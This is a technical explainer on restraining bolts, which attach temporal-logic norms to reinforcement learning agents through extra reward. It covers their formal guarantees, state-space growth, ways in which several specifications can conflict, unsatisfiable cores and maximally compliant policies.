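# Several restraining specifications on one learning agent, and what happens when they conflict

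## How restraining bolts work and how several are attached to one agent

A restraining bolt is a set of rules about behaviour over time that an outside party, the authority, adds to a machine that learns from rewards. The authority gives extra reward when the behaviour fits the rules, or a penalty when it does not, and the ordinary learning process then adjusts the behaviour. The authority does not rewrite the machine's program or block any of its actions. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method and named it after the device that droid owners in Star Wars use to control their droids.

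One agent can have several rules. A hospital delivery robot might have one rule from the fire-safety office that forbids certain corridors and another from the pharmacy that sets how soon medicines must reach a ward. The robot can follow both on most days, but not when the only quick route goes through a forbidden corridor. What it does then depends on how its builders combined the two rules into the reward it learned from. In most research on this question, a single designer writes all the rules, so claims about rules from independent authorities are often inferred from the mathematics rather than based on a reported experiment.

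### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state s and picks an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a, and the agent receives a numerical reward. This model is a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent knows the possible states and actions but has to learn the transition probabilities and rewards by acting.

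A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives in ten steps is worth about 35 now. With γ = 0.999, it is worth about 99. The choice of γ can therefore change which of two routes an agent prefers, even if nothing else differs.

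Many learning methods estimate a Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the expected discounted sum of rewards that the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Once the agent has good estimates for the best policy, it can choose the action with the highest Q-value in its current state. Q-learning, used in most experiments on restraining bolts with several rules, updates these estimates after every step.

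A plain reinforcement learner does not treat forbidden actions as a separate category, so the influence of a rule expressed as reward depends on the size of that reward relative to the agent's other rewards.

### Two descriptions of one world

An authority often cares about things the agent cannot perceive. De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a cocktail party. The robot perceives its position and the locations of the drinks, snacks and people. It earns a reward for each delivery, and from that reward alone it learns to bring one item to any person by the shortest path. It cannot tell guests apart or remember who has received what.

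The authority also wants the robot to serve exactly one drink and one snack to every guest, and not to serve alcohol to minors. To check this, the authority needs to know each guest's identity and age, and what the guest has already received. In a real installation, a face-recognition service could supply some of this information to the bolt, and the robot itself would not need it.

Formally, a feature is any function of the world state. One group of features makes up the agent's state s, and a second group, defined on the same set of world states, makes up the configuration ℓ of fluents. Fluents are the true-or-false statements that the authority uses to judge behaviour, such as "the robot has just handed an alcoholic drink to a minor". For simplicity, the 2019 definition assumes that the two groups do not overlap.

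De Giacomo and colleagues do not specify how the two groups relate, for instance which table position belongs to which guest, as a classical approach in knowledge representation would. Both groups describe the same world, so an action that changes one will often change the other, and the agent can learn the correlation through trial and error. The bolt only needs to assess the sequence of events that the agent produces, and it contains no model of how the world or the agent works.

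*Restraining Bolts for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020), a shorter version of the work, contrasts the agent's low-level, "subsymbolic" features with the bolt's high-level symbolic features. It explains the gap between them by the interests of "independent parties", namely the builder of the agent and the authority that restrains the agent. Neither version discusses two authorities that are independent of each other.

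### From a rule to an automaton

The authority writes its rules in linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf. A trace is the sequence of fluent configurations over a run. LTLf adds two operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not". The formula ○φ ("next φ") holds if there is a next step and φ holds there. The formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds if ψ becomes true at some step and φ holds at every step before it. Two abbreviations built from these are ◇φ, which means that φ holds now or at some later step, and □φ, which means that φ holds now and at every later step.

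The run ends, so its last step has no next step. This makes ○φ false at the last step whatever φ is, so "not next φ" does not mean the same as "next not φ". The 2019 results also cover LDLf, which includes regular expressions and is more expressive than LTLf, but the later work on conflicts uses LTLf.

Take a guest called Anna, who is sixteen. Let d stand for "the robot has just handed Anna a drink" and m for "the robot has just handed alcohol to a minor". Two of the party rules then become:

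- Exactly one drink for Anna: ◇d ∧ □(d → ¬○◇d)
- No alcohol for minors: □¬m

The first formula has two parts: Anna gets a drink at some point, and whenever she gets one, no further drink follows.

A computer can translate every LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). The DFA has a finite set Q of states, a starting state, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives the next state from the current state and the current truth values of the fluents. The DFA is in an accepting state exactly when the run so far satisfies the formula.

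The automaton for Anna's drink has three states, labeled here "none", "one" and "too many". Only "one" is accepting, and the automaton can never leave "too many". The automaton for the alcohol rule has two states. It starts in "intact", which is accepting, moves to "broken" the first time m is true, and stays there.

The Markov property requires the current state to contain everything relevant to the agent's next choice. Whether the robot should serve Anna a drink depends on whether it has already served her, but its own state doesn't record this. It may stand at the same spot with the same juice in its gripper before and after serving her. An automaton records the relevant part of the past as a single symbol, which the agent can treat as one more feature of the current state.

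### Several rules, one reward

The 2019 definition allows for any number of rules from the outset. A restraining bolt is a pair

RB = ⟨L, {(φ₁, r₁), …, (φₘ, rₘ)}⟩

where L is the set of possible fluent configurations, each φᵢ is a formula over the fluents, and rᵢ is the reward for satisfying it. Each pair (φᵢ, rᵢ) is one restraining specification. Every formula gets its own automaton, with state set Qᵢ, and the agent learns in an extended MDP whose states come from

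Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S.

A state in this extended MDP is a list: the current state of every automaton, followed by the agent's own state. When the agent acts, the world changes, and the agent's sensors deliver a new s′ while the bolt's sensors deliver a new ℓ′. Each automaton reads ℓ′ and moves to its next state qᵢ′. The agent then receives the reward

R(s, a, s′) + Σ rᵢ, summed over every i for which qᵢ′ is accepting.

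The first term is the reward for the agent's original task. The second is the contribution of the bolt.

Suppose that the task pays 20 for each delivery, that the drink rule has a reward of 10 and that the alcohol rule has a reward of 2. These numbers are made up for illustration. A short run might then look like this:

| Step | Event | Drink rule | Alcohol rule | Task reward | Bolt reward | Sum |
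|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot drives to the bar | none | intact | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Robot hands Anna a juice | one | intact | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| 3 | Robot returns to the bar | one | intact | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | Robot hands Anna a beer | too many | broken | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | Robot drives away | too many | broken | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The alcohol rule gives reward from the first step, before the robot has served anyone, because a run in which nothing has happened yet satisfies "no alcohol for minors". To avoid this, an authority can add a fluent called Done, which becomes true when the episode ends, and write the formula so that it gives reward only then. Step-by-step reward can also lead an agent to prolong its run, so Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance.

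It makes a difference whether an authority joins its demands into one formula or lists them separately. De Giacomo and colleagues express the whole cocktail-party specification as a single formula. A single formula pays all or nothing: once the robot has given one guest a second drink, it can never satisfy the formula again, and the bolt gives it no further reason to keep alcohol away from minors. With separate formulas the other rewards stay within reach. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, regard this separate rewarding of formulas as precisely the property that makes restraining bolts suitable for social and legal norms, which people sometimes break. (MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent has several reward functions at once.)

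The definition would also let one combine bolts written by two different authorities into a single restraining bolt, by pooling their fluents and putting all their formulas on one list. De Giacomo and colleagues do not carry out this merger; it is an inference from their definitions. They do point out that one can enlarge the set of fluents arbitrarily, and that only the fluents that appear in some formula play an active role. The definition does not require the formulas to be compatible with each other, or the authorities to choose rewards on a common scale.

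### What Theorem 6 guarantees

Theorem 6, the main result of the 2019 paper, shows that learning with a restraining bolt reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning in the extended MDP. An agent that finds an optimal policy there has also found one for the original problem, in which it collects its task reward and all the bolt's rewards. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning therefore work unmodified, and the builder only has to give the agent some additional features and reward.

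The proof has three stages. De Giacomo and colleagues first treat the task reward as if it also came from temporal formulas, so that all rewards are for runs. They then apply an equivalence that Ronen Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi proved in 2018, which turns rewards for runs into rewards for single steps by adding the automaton states to the state of the world. The resulting state still includes the fluents ℓ, which the agent cannot see. Finally, they show that the agent does not need them, because the value of an optimal policy does not depend on ℓ once the automaton states and the agent's own state are known.

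That last stage seems to need a condition that the proof does not state, namely that the agent's features and the automaton states together carry all the information that helps to predict what comes next. De Giacomo and colleagues argue that the current fluents ℓ drop out because one can compute the next automaton states from the current ones and the next fluents ℓ′. This is true of the automata, but the current fluents may still help to predict the next ones. Suppose a lamp that the robot cannot see switches on and off at alternate steps, and a rule rewards the robot for entering a room while the lamp is on. Until the robot succeeds, the automaton remains in its starting state. Neither that state nor the robot's own features reveal whether the lamp is on now, which the robot would need to know to time its entry. The condition appears to hold in the cocktail-party experiment, where the guests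 stay in fixed places and a guest's position therefore determines the guest's age. It would become harder to check with several authorities that each bring their own fluents, though this too is an inference and not a published finding.

Even where the theorem applies in full, it guarantees only a policy that is optimal for the sum of task and bolt rewards, not one that satisfies every formula, or even any of them. In the example of Anna, suppose that the bolt gives its rewards of 10 and 2 only once, at the end of the episode. Handing her the beer after the juice earns the robot 20 for a delivery and loses it 12 in bolt rewards. If the robot has no more rewarding use for its time, and if one ignores discounting, the optimal policy is to hand her the beer. The two rules are compatible and the robot could have followed both, but it breaks them because the delivery reward is larger than the bolt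 rewards it loses.

The paper acknowledges that the bolt does not guarantee that the agent obeys the rules during training and, unlike some competing methods, does not guarantee strict obedience afterwards either. An authority can choose any features and write any formula, including one that no behaviour could satisfy, and as the paper puts it, "You can't teach pigs to fly". The paper also says that with enough training the policy will, in general, satisfy the specifications. The two statements can be reconciled if the second applies only to rules that the agent is able to follow and rewards that are large enough. How large the rewards should be is outside the paper's scope, but the authority only needs to know the order of magnitude of the agent's task rewards so that it can scale its own to match.

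Formally checking whether an optimal policy obeys the rules requires modeling how the agent's actions affect the fluents, then applying a technique such as model checking, which searches a model of a system for violations. Users of the method can otherwise skip this link between the two descriptions.

### What the agent sees

The agent receives its own features, the current state of each automaton, and the rewards, but not the fluents or the formulas. In the cocktail party example, the robot's input contains a symbol that changes when the robot serves Anna, but nothing that stands for "Anna", "sixteen" or "alcohol".

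The agent needs the automaton states to behave differently before and after it has fulfilled part of a rule. The states also reveal some information about the fluents. If the alcohol automaton moves from "intact" to "broken" when the robot hands over a beer at the corner table, the agent has in effect learned something about the guest there, even though no one has given it the guest's age. An authority that wants to keep its fluents confidential would have to take such inferences into account.

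The agent also cannot foresee what an action will do to an automaton until it has tried the action. It learns about a rule from the consequences of its actions, and its updates use the sum of the rewards. If one rule adds 10 at some step and another subtracts 10, a single Q-function gets the same update as if neither rule existed, although the automaton states still record what happened.

### The 2019 experiments

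De Giacomo and colleagues trained their agents in simulation with three interchangeable programs: a simulator of the world, a process that evaluates the formulas, and the learning agent. The learning algorithm was n-step Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, with γ = 0.999. To speed up learning, the bolt gave part of a reward early, as the automaton progressed towards an accepting state.

In the first scenario the agent played Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent received only the position of the paddle and the position and direction of the ball. The bolt tracked which bricks remained, and its rule was that the agent must clear the columns from left to right. De Giacomo and colleagues attached the same bolt to two agents, one that could only move the paddle and one that could also fire straight upwards. Both learned to clear the columns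 in the required order, but with different policies. The agent that could fire trained for five minutes on a wall of 4 by 6 bricks, and the agent that could only move trained for an hour on a slightly smaller wall.

The second scenario used Sapientino, an educational game in which a small robot visits coloured cells on a 5-by-7 board and beeps to announce each visit. Each of the seven colours has three cells. One bolt required the robot to visit two cells of every colour, in a fixed order of colours, and a second bolt required all three. The robot's own features were its position and heading, so without the bolt it could learn to move around but not to match colours. The researchers again varied the agent, using one robot that could move in any of four directions and another that had to turn before it could drive.

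The cocktail party simulation had two guests, so a perfect run consisted of four deliveries. After about one minute of simulation, the robot had settled on a policy that satisfied the specification.

These experiments show that the separation of features works in practice and that agents and bolts can be swapped freely, but they provide little evidence about conflict. The researchers trained the agent on each problem long enough that it always found a policy consistent with the specification, so every specification they used could be satisfied. In the Breakout and cocktail party problems, the bolt consisted of a single formula, so no two separately rewarded rules competed. The training program also restarted the episode whenever an automaton reached a state from which success was no longer possible, so the agents never practiced behaving well after a breach.

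### How the state space grows

Each additional rule multiplies the number of states. If the agent has |S| states of its own and the automaton for rule i has nᵢ states, then the extended MDP has up to

|S| × n₁ × n₂ × … × nₘ

states. Consider an agent on a board of 35 squares, the size of the Sapientino board, whose own state is simply the square it occupies. With one three-state automaton the extended MDP has 105 states. With five such automata it has 8,505, and with ten it has 2,066,715. If the agent can choose among four actions, a complete table of Q-values for the ten-rule case has more than eight million entries, and the agent has to visit most of the relevant ones many times before its estimates are reliable.

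Listing rules separately keeps the remaining rewards within reach after a breach, but it makes this growth worse. For two guests, the party rules split into four formulas such as "exactly one drink for Anna", with three states each, and one alcohol formula with two states. That gives up to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 162 combinations. A single formula that joins all five demands needs an automaton of only 17 states: sixteen for the possible sets of completed deliveries, and one for any breach, regardless of which rule the robot broke.

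The automata themselves can also be large, since in the worst case the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Neufeld and colleagues consider this less of a problem because the size in practice depends on how many temporal operators a formula contains and how deeply they nest, and most norms are simple in this respect. Many combinations of automaton states also never occur, and a program can ignore those. Still, the state counts multiply across rules regardless of who writes them, so an authority that adds a modest rule enlarges the learning problem for all the others. This follows from the formula above, but the literature on restraining bolts does not discuss it as an issue between authorities.

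### The Travelling Merchant

Most later experiments on conflicting rules use a small grid world called the Travelling Merchant. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni introduced it in 2022 in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and later papers adapted it. The original version extends a resource-gathering game that Leon Barrett and Srini Narayanan used in 2008 to study agents with several objectives.

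The agent is a merchant who travels from home to a market on the other side of the map. It can collect wood from squares with trees and ore from squares with rocks by performing the action "extract" there. In the first version, it also had to pick up the resource after extracting it. After leaving a square, the merchant cannot return to it on the next move.

Other squares are dangerous because bandits attack the merchant there. The merchant can end the attack by fighting or by negotiating, which means unloading its goods and handing them over. It can also try to escape, but the researchers set the probability of failure to 1, so trying only brings damage and the attack continues.

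The merchant earns a reward for each resource it gathers and another for each one it unloads at the market. It receives a penalty for unloading goods anywhere else, so negotiating with bandits reduces its total reward. In a miniature version of the map that Neufeld and colleagues use as a worked example, the merchant earns 50 points for gathering a resource and 100 for unloading one at the market.

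The fluents record what kind of square the merchant is on, whether bandits are attacking it, whether the sun has gone down, and which goods it carries. In later versions of the environment, rules can also refer directly to actions, whereas the formulas in the 2019 bolt refer only to fluents. A rule such as "do not extract wood from trees" concerns what the merchant does on a square, which cannot always be inferred from the resulting state.

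A second departure, more important for the question of separate authorities, is that a single labelling function in the merchant experiments computes all the fluents from the agent's own state and action. A gap between what the agent perceives and what the authority judges motivated the original bolt. Here that gap mostly disappears, and every rule uses the same vocabulary. This removes the difficulty with hidden fluents in the proof of Theorem 6. It also means that the experiments model one designer with several rules, rather than several authorities who each observe the world differently.

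The map's layout sets up the conflicts. Every route from home to the market crosses one dangerous square near the start. The merchant can avoid a second dangerous square further on, but the route through it offers more resources. The merchant also has to reach the market by sunset, and a shorter, less profitable route makes this possible. Neufeld and colleagues trained the merchant for 3,000 episodes without any rules, and it took the route with the most resources and fought the bandits in both dangerous squares.

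## When specifications cannot all be satisfied

The merchant cannot both reach the market by sunset and stay out of dangerous squares, because every route to the market crosses one. This conflict comes from the map and can't be detected from the two rules alone. Other rules conflict because their formulas contradict each other, because the agent can satisfy them all only with luck, or because following them would make the agent lose too much of its task reward. Each kind of conflict has its own test, and some tests require more knowledge of the environment than others. Neufeld (2023) reviewed existing methods for teaching norms to learning agents in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* and found that they coped mainly with small sets of mutually consistent obligations and prohibitions.

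### Formulas that contradict each other

Suppose one authority demands exactly one drink for Anna and another demands that she never get a drink, □¬d. No run satisfies both, which follows from the formulas alone. To check for such conflicts, the tester combines the automata of all the formulas into a product automaton, which processes a run through every component in parallel and accepts when they all accept. If no sequence of fluent configurations leads from its starting state to an accepting one, the product automaton is "empty" and the formulas are contradictory.

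In Anna's case the product starts in (none, intact) and would have to reach (one, intact). It stays in (none, intact) until she gets her first drink. That drink takes it to (one, broken), and the second automaton never leaves "broken".

Deciding whether an LTLf formula is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can do it with memory that grows polynomially with the formula's length, but the problem is as hard as any other with that property, and all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, note that the problem becomes NP-complete if the length of the run is bounded. A satisfying run may still be hard to find, but it is quick to check. The bounded version suits reinforcement learning because training episodes usually have a maximum number of steps. A builder who has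 already made the automata for a restraining bolt can also search the product of those automata directly for a satisfying run.

The test detects only conflicts between fluents that the formulas share. If the fire-safety office writes "in corridor C" and the pharmacy writes "on the north route" for the same floor area, the test treats the two as unrelated. By the definition of LTLf, two formulas that share no fluent and are each satisfiable alone can contradict each other only over the length of the run. Rules from independent authorities with separate vocabularies would therefore almost always pass the test, even if they conflict badly in practice. This is an inference, because the work on satisfiability assumes one shared set of fluents.

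### Conflicts that come from the environment

The merchant's two rules pass the logical test, because one can describe a run in which the merchant reaches the market before sunset and never enters a dangerous square. However, no such run is possible on the map. To find this out, the tester searches the extended MDP from the start state, following every transition that has a positive probability under some action, and looks for a state in which the episode can end with all automata accepting. The search requires a list of the possible transitions and the fluents they produce, but not the probabilities.

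If the search fails, the authority will want to know which of its rules the agent can still satisfy together. The standard methods for constructing a strategy from temporal formulas do not help, since they return either a strategy for the whole specification or nothing. Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues (2026) criticise this limitation in *Multi-Property Synthesis* and compute every achievable combination at once. They pair each state of the product automaton with each set of rules that already holds there. They then work backwards, pairing a state with a set of rules whenever the agent has an action that leads to a state already paired with that set, whatever the environment does next. When no more pairs can be added, the sets paired with the starting state are all the combinations that the agent can guarantee. A compact symbolic encoding made this up to a hundred times faster than solving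 a separate problem for every subset of rules.

Their guarantee has to hold even if the environment responds in the worst possible way, which is stricter than an MDP requires. If a door opens with probability one half at each attempt, an agent that keeps trying will get through with probability 1, but a hostile environment could keep the door shut forever. A restrained learner may therefore still be able to satisfy a combination of specifications that fails their test.

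The best achievable set can also depend on what happens during the run. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two approaches. The agent can commit in advance to a largest set of objectives that it can guarantee, or it can maximise the objectives it actually meets, which may differ from one run to the next. In a third variant, the agent improves its strategy during a run when a stronger guarantee becomes possible.

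### Conflicts that depend on chance

Suppose the hospital robot can obey both the fire-safety office and the pharmacy by taking a lift, and the lift works on 80% of days. When the lift is out of order, the robot must either use the forbidden corridor or deliver late. It can satisfy the fire-safety rule every day by never using the corridor, or the pharmacy's rule every day by always using it, but it can satisfy both on at most 80% of days.

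A reachability search would report that joint compliance is possible, which is true but not very helpful. The more informative figure is the maximum probability of joint satisfaction. For a state x of the extended MDP, it obeys

p(x) = max over actions a of Σ P(x, a, x′) · p(x′),

where P is the transition probability and the sum runs over all next states x′. The value is 1 where the episode ends with every automaton accepting and 0 where it ends otherwise. A program can start from 0 in all the other states and apply the equation repeatedly until the values settle. This requires the transition probabilities.

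The joint probability of keeping both rules doesn't show which rule the robot keeps on days when the lift fails. Weinhuber and colleagues point to a 2007 method by Etessami and colleagues that gives each rule its own minimum probability and checks whether one strategy can meet all the minimums. In the hospital, one of the two rules fails whenever the lift does, so the two probabilities can total at most 1.8. The robot can reach 0.9 for each rule by using the corridor on half of the days when the lift fails, but it cannot reach 0.95 for one and 0.9 for the other. Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz, in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), instead look for the policy most likely to keep as many important norms as possible, for as long as possible.

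### Conflicts with the task

Rules that are compatible with each other can still keep an agent from completing its task. When Neufeld and colleagues gave the merchant only the rule against dangerous squares, it obeyed the rule but sold nothing, circling near its home until the episode timed out.

One can measure this kind of conflict by how much expected task reward the agent must give up to comply, which is the highest that any policy achieves minus the highest that a compliant policy achieves. Calculating this requires the task rewards as well as the transition probabilities.

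A badly designed bolt can also make a rule and a task incompatible when they need not be. Neufeld and colleagues work through an example on their miniature map, which has one dangerous square, one tree and one rock. The rule forbids the merchant to extract wood, the bolt gives a reward of r for every step in which the rule is intact, and γ is 0.9. The merchant should extract only the ore and sell it. For this to beat selling both goods, r must exceed 50 + 100γ⁶, or about 103.1. But the merchant could also stay in the dangerous square and try to escape from the bandits fifteen times, receiving r each time. For the ore-only trip to beat that, r must be below 60.0, so no value satisfies both conditions. If the bolt instead subtracts r when the merchant extracts wood, only the first condition remains, and by the same arithmetic any penalty above 103.1 works.

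### Which tests a learner can run

| Conflict | Test | What the tester must know |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas contradict each other | Is the product automaton empty? | The formulas |
| Environment rules out joint compliance | Can an episode end with every automaton accepting? | Also the possible transitions and their fluents |
| Joint compliance depends on chance | What is the maximum probability of such an ending? | Also the transition probabilities |
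| Rules conflict with the task | How much task reward does the best compliant policy lose? | Also the task rewards |

Q-learning is model-free (it uses no model of the environment), so a builder who relies on it can run only the first test in advance. Neufeld and colleagues make the related complaint that earlier methods for conflicting norms, including Kasenberg and Scheutz's, work only for agents that have a model.

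A single training episode that ends with every automaton accepting proves that the rules are consistent and that the environment permits joint compliance. Failed episodes are much weaker evidence that joint compliance is impossible. If the agent's exploration satisfies all the rules together in one episode per thousand on average, there is still about a 37% chance that it never does so in a thousand episodes.

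A builder could also train a separate agent whose only reward is an undiscounted 1 when an episode ends with every automaton accepting. Under the best policy, the expected reward equals the maximum probability of satisfying all the specifications together, so the trained agent's average reward is an estimate of that probability. A low estimate may mean that the specifications conflict or that the agent has not learned enough yet.

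### Three inspectors

Checking rules in pairs is tempting, especially if each new authority compares its rule with the existing ones one at a time. A small made-up example shows why this is not enough. Three inspectors each want an agent to visit places in a certain order:

- A before B: ¬b U a
- B before C: ¬c U b
- C before A: ¬a U c

Here a, b and c are true when the agent is at A, B and C, respectively. The first formula requires the agent to visit A eventually and to avoid B until then. The agent can be in only one place at a time.

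Every pair of rules is easy to satisfy. Going to A and then B satisfies the first two, going to B and then C satisfies the last two, and going to C and then A satisfies the first and the last. But whichever place the agent visits first, it breaks one rule:

| First visit | A before B | B before C | C before A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | satisfied | still open | broken |
| B | broken | satisfied | still open |
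| C | still open | broken | satisfied |

Each automaton has three states (open, satisfied and broken), so the product has 27. The agent can reach ten of these, but not the one in which all three rules are satisfied.

The formulas are nevertheless logically consistent. Let t_A, t_B and t_C be the times of the first visits. The first formula requires t_A ≤ t_B, because "until" allows b to become true at the same step as a. The other two require t_B ≤ t_C and t_C ≤ t_A. Together they force all three times to be equal, and a run in which a, b and c become true at the same step satisfies all three formulas. Such a run is allowed because the formulas do not specify that A, B and C are different places.

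If one adds that fact as a further formula, □¬(a ∧ b), the logical test can detect the contradiction. *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes a similar case, in which a restaurant robot has one requirement for each of two tables and a separate formula rules out being at both at once. How many conflicts count as logical therefore depends on how much of the environment someone has written as formulas.

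The result also depends on whether the specifications require any visits. If the inspectors only object to visits in the wrong order, the agent can satisfy all three by never visiting A, B or C, so an authority that wants something done has to require it explicitly.

The example extends to any number of inspectors arranged in a circle. With ten, any nine can be satisfied together but all ten cannot, so all 45 pairwise checks would pass. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that large systems easily end up with requirements that nobody can implement together, because the requirements come from different design perspectives. This observation is about the parts of one design project. It is a fairly safe inference that independent authorities would have the same problem, because they have even less reason to compare their requirements.

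### Finding the rules responsible

The remedy is to test the whole set first and look for the conflicting formulas only if that test fails. An unsatisfiable core is a subset of the formulas that is contradictory by itself. *Computing unsatisfiable cores for LTLf specifications* (Roveri, Di Ciccio and colleagues, 2022) defines a core as minimal if removing any one of its formulas makes the rest satisfiable, and as minimum if no other core has fewer formulas. The simplest way to find a minimal core is to remove one formula at a time and test the remainder. If the remainder is still contradictory, the formula stays out, and otherwise it goes back in.

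In the inspectors example, suppose the specification also contains three formulas, each ruling out being at two of the places A, B and C at the same time. The inspectors' rules require all three visits to happen at once, so adding any one of these formulas creates a contradiction. This gives three minimal cores, each made up of the three rules and one of the formulas. The formulas describe facts about the places that can't be changed, so one of the inspectors' rules has to change.

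Roveri and colleagues built four tools for extracting cores and found that each succeeded on some specifications where others returned nothing. The fastest tool found the smallest core in only about half of the cases. A single core may also be misleading, because a specification can have exponentially many minimal cores and repairing one leaves the others in place.

*Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas* (Ielo, Mazzotta and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that lists all the minimal unsatisfiable cores of a specification. Each core is a set of formulas that cannot all be satisfied together, but could be if any one were removed. The program first looks for minimal sets of formulas that no run of up to k steps can satisfy. A second program then checks whether a longer run would satisfy the set, and if so, the search starts again with a larger k. On 2,079 contradictory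 specifications, with a limit of five minutes each, the program produced the complete list for 1,273. Some of the others had thousands of cores, too many for a person to read through.

The intermediate sets are also relevant to reinforcement learning. A rule that requires something to happen at the sixth step is satisfiable, but not in an episode that ends after three steps. The unbounded test does not detect this conflict, which arises from the learner's step limit.

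Fionda and colleagues cite two 2026 AAAI papers on computing unsatisfiable cores. *LTLGuard* (2026) describes a method in which small language models help translate requirements into temporal logic. A checker then returns either a run that satisfies the resulting specification or an unsatisfiable core, which the user or the translation program can use to correct the specification.

A core explains why no run can satisfy a set of formulas, whereas Fionda and colleagues explain individual runs. If the agent goes to A first, observing that it was at A and not at C at the first step is enough to explain why it broke "C before A". Such explanations can help with diagnosis after training.

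Cores cover only contradictions between formulas. One could find conflicts that come from the environment by using the achievable combinations of rules that Weinhuber and colleagues compute. If none of these combinations contains a given set of rules, the agent cannot guarantee all the rules in that set. The smallest such sets serve as the equivalent of cores.

### The maximally compliant policy

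If the agent cannot keep every rule, one might still hope for a policy that keeps each rule as well as possible. Neufeld and colleagues formalized this idea in 2025 for normative restraining bolts. These bolts contain violation specifications, which are formulas that become true when the agent breaks a rule. For "no alcohol for minors", the violation specification is ◇m. An automaton counts 1 each time it detects a violation, then resets so that it can count the next one.

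For rule i, let Vᵢ(s) be the negative of the expected discounted number of violations when the agent starts in state s of the extended MDP. A policy is maximally compliant if, for every rule and in every state, it achieves the highest Vᵢ(s) that any policy could achieve. With γ = 0.9, two violations ten and eleven steps from now together count as about 0.66 of a violation, less than a single violation now.

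Such a policy does not always exist. Neufeld and colleagues state what they need as Condition 1. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best achievable value for rule i after taking action a in state s, as if rule i were the only objective. The condition requires that for every state s,

⋂ᵢ argmaxₐ Qᵢ(s, a) ≠ ∅.

In words, every state must offer at least one action that is optimal for each rule taken alone.

To prove that this suffices, let π\* be a policy that takes such an action in every state. Since the action is optimal for every rule, the best value for any one rule in the current state equals γ times the expected best value in the next state, minus the violations counted at this step. Applying this equation repeatedly shows that the best value equals the value π\* accumulates over the first n steps plus a remainder multiplied by γⁿ. Because γ is below 1, the remainder term goes to zero as n grows, so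 the value of π\* is the best value. This holds for every rule with the same policy, so π\* is maximally compliant. Neufeld and colleagues omit the step-by-step expansion, which is a standard result about MDPs.

The inspector example shows how the condition fails. Suppose the inspectors penalise only visits in the wrong order, and the agent is at a junction where it must enter A, B or C. For "A before B" alone, A and C are both optimal, because the agent can still go to A after C. For "B before C", A and B are optimal, and for "C before A", B and C are optimal. Any two of these sets share an action, but no action is in all three.

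A maximally compliant policy may still break rules. If the agent will violate a rule whatever it does, all actions are equally good for that rule, so any of them meets Condition 1 as far as that rule is concerned. The condition also doesn't include the task, so the merchant that circled near its home was maximally compliant with its only rule.

### Does Condition 1 demand too much?

Condition 1 applies to every state of the extended MDP, including rooms the agent never enters and combinations of automaton states that never occur. A single unresolvable conflict in a locked room makes the condition fail, even if the agent could satisfy every specification from its starting state.

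Condition 1 must hold in every state because the definition of maximal compliance also covers every state. A policy that is best for every rule in every state must choose an action in each state that is optimal for every rule, so Condition 1 is necessary as well as sufficient. For an agent with a known starting state, it would be enough that some policy chooses a jointly optimal action in every state it can reach from the start. The same proof works, because the expansion only visits such states. Neufeld and colleagues do not state this weaker condition, but they make a similar concession about computing weights when they note that in practice only the possible starting states matter.

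The stronger version is useful for rules about what to do after a breach, because those rules apply in states that a compliant agent avoids. Suppose that the merchant must stay out of dangerous squares, must unload its goods if bandits attack it there, and must never unload outside the market. It can follow all three rules on a map with a safe road, but if it ends up among the bandits, by accident or during training, the second and third rules contradict each other. Condition 1 would reveal this conflict, but the weaker version would not if the chosen policy never leads there.

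For true dilemmas, in which obeying one rule means breaking another, Neufeld and colleagues drop the condition and rank the rules.

### Why joining the rules into one formula fails

An authority could join its rules with "and" and attach one reward to the result, but this makes the bolt useless when the agent cannot satisfy all the rules together. At the cocktail party, where the robot could keep every rule, it made the reward all or nothing. The agent can never satisfy the conjunction of the three inspectors' rules, so it never receives the reward and learns as if it had no bolt. A penalty for violating the conjunction does no better, because the agent incurs it at every step whatever it does. At most, the penalty gives the agent a reason to end the run early. With three separate rewards, the agent could still get two by going to A and then B.

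The other problem concerns contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only once the agent has broken another rule. Let p mean that the merchant is in a dangerous square, k that bandits are attacking it, and u that it unloads its goods. The primary rule is □¬p, and the contrary-to-duty rule is □((p ∧ k) → u). If p is never true, the second formula holds automatically, so

□¬p ∧ □((p ∧ k) → u) is equivalent to □¬p.

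The conjunction of the two rules has the same two-state automaton as the primary rule, "never enter a dangerous square", has alone. After the first breach, the automaton stays in "broken" whether the merchant unloads or fights, so the rule meant to govern what the merchant does after a breach has no effect on the reward.

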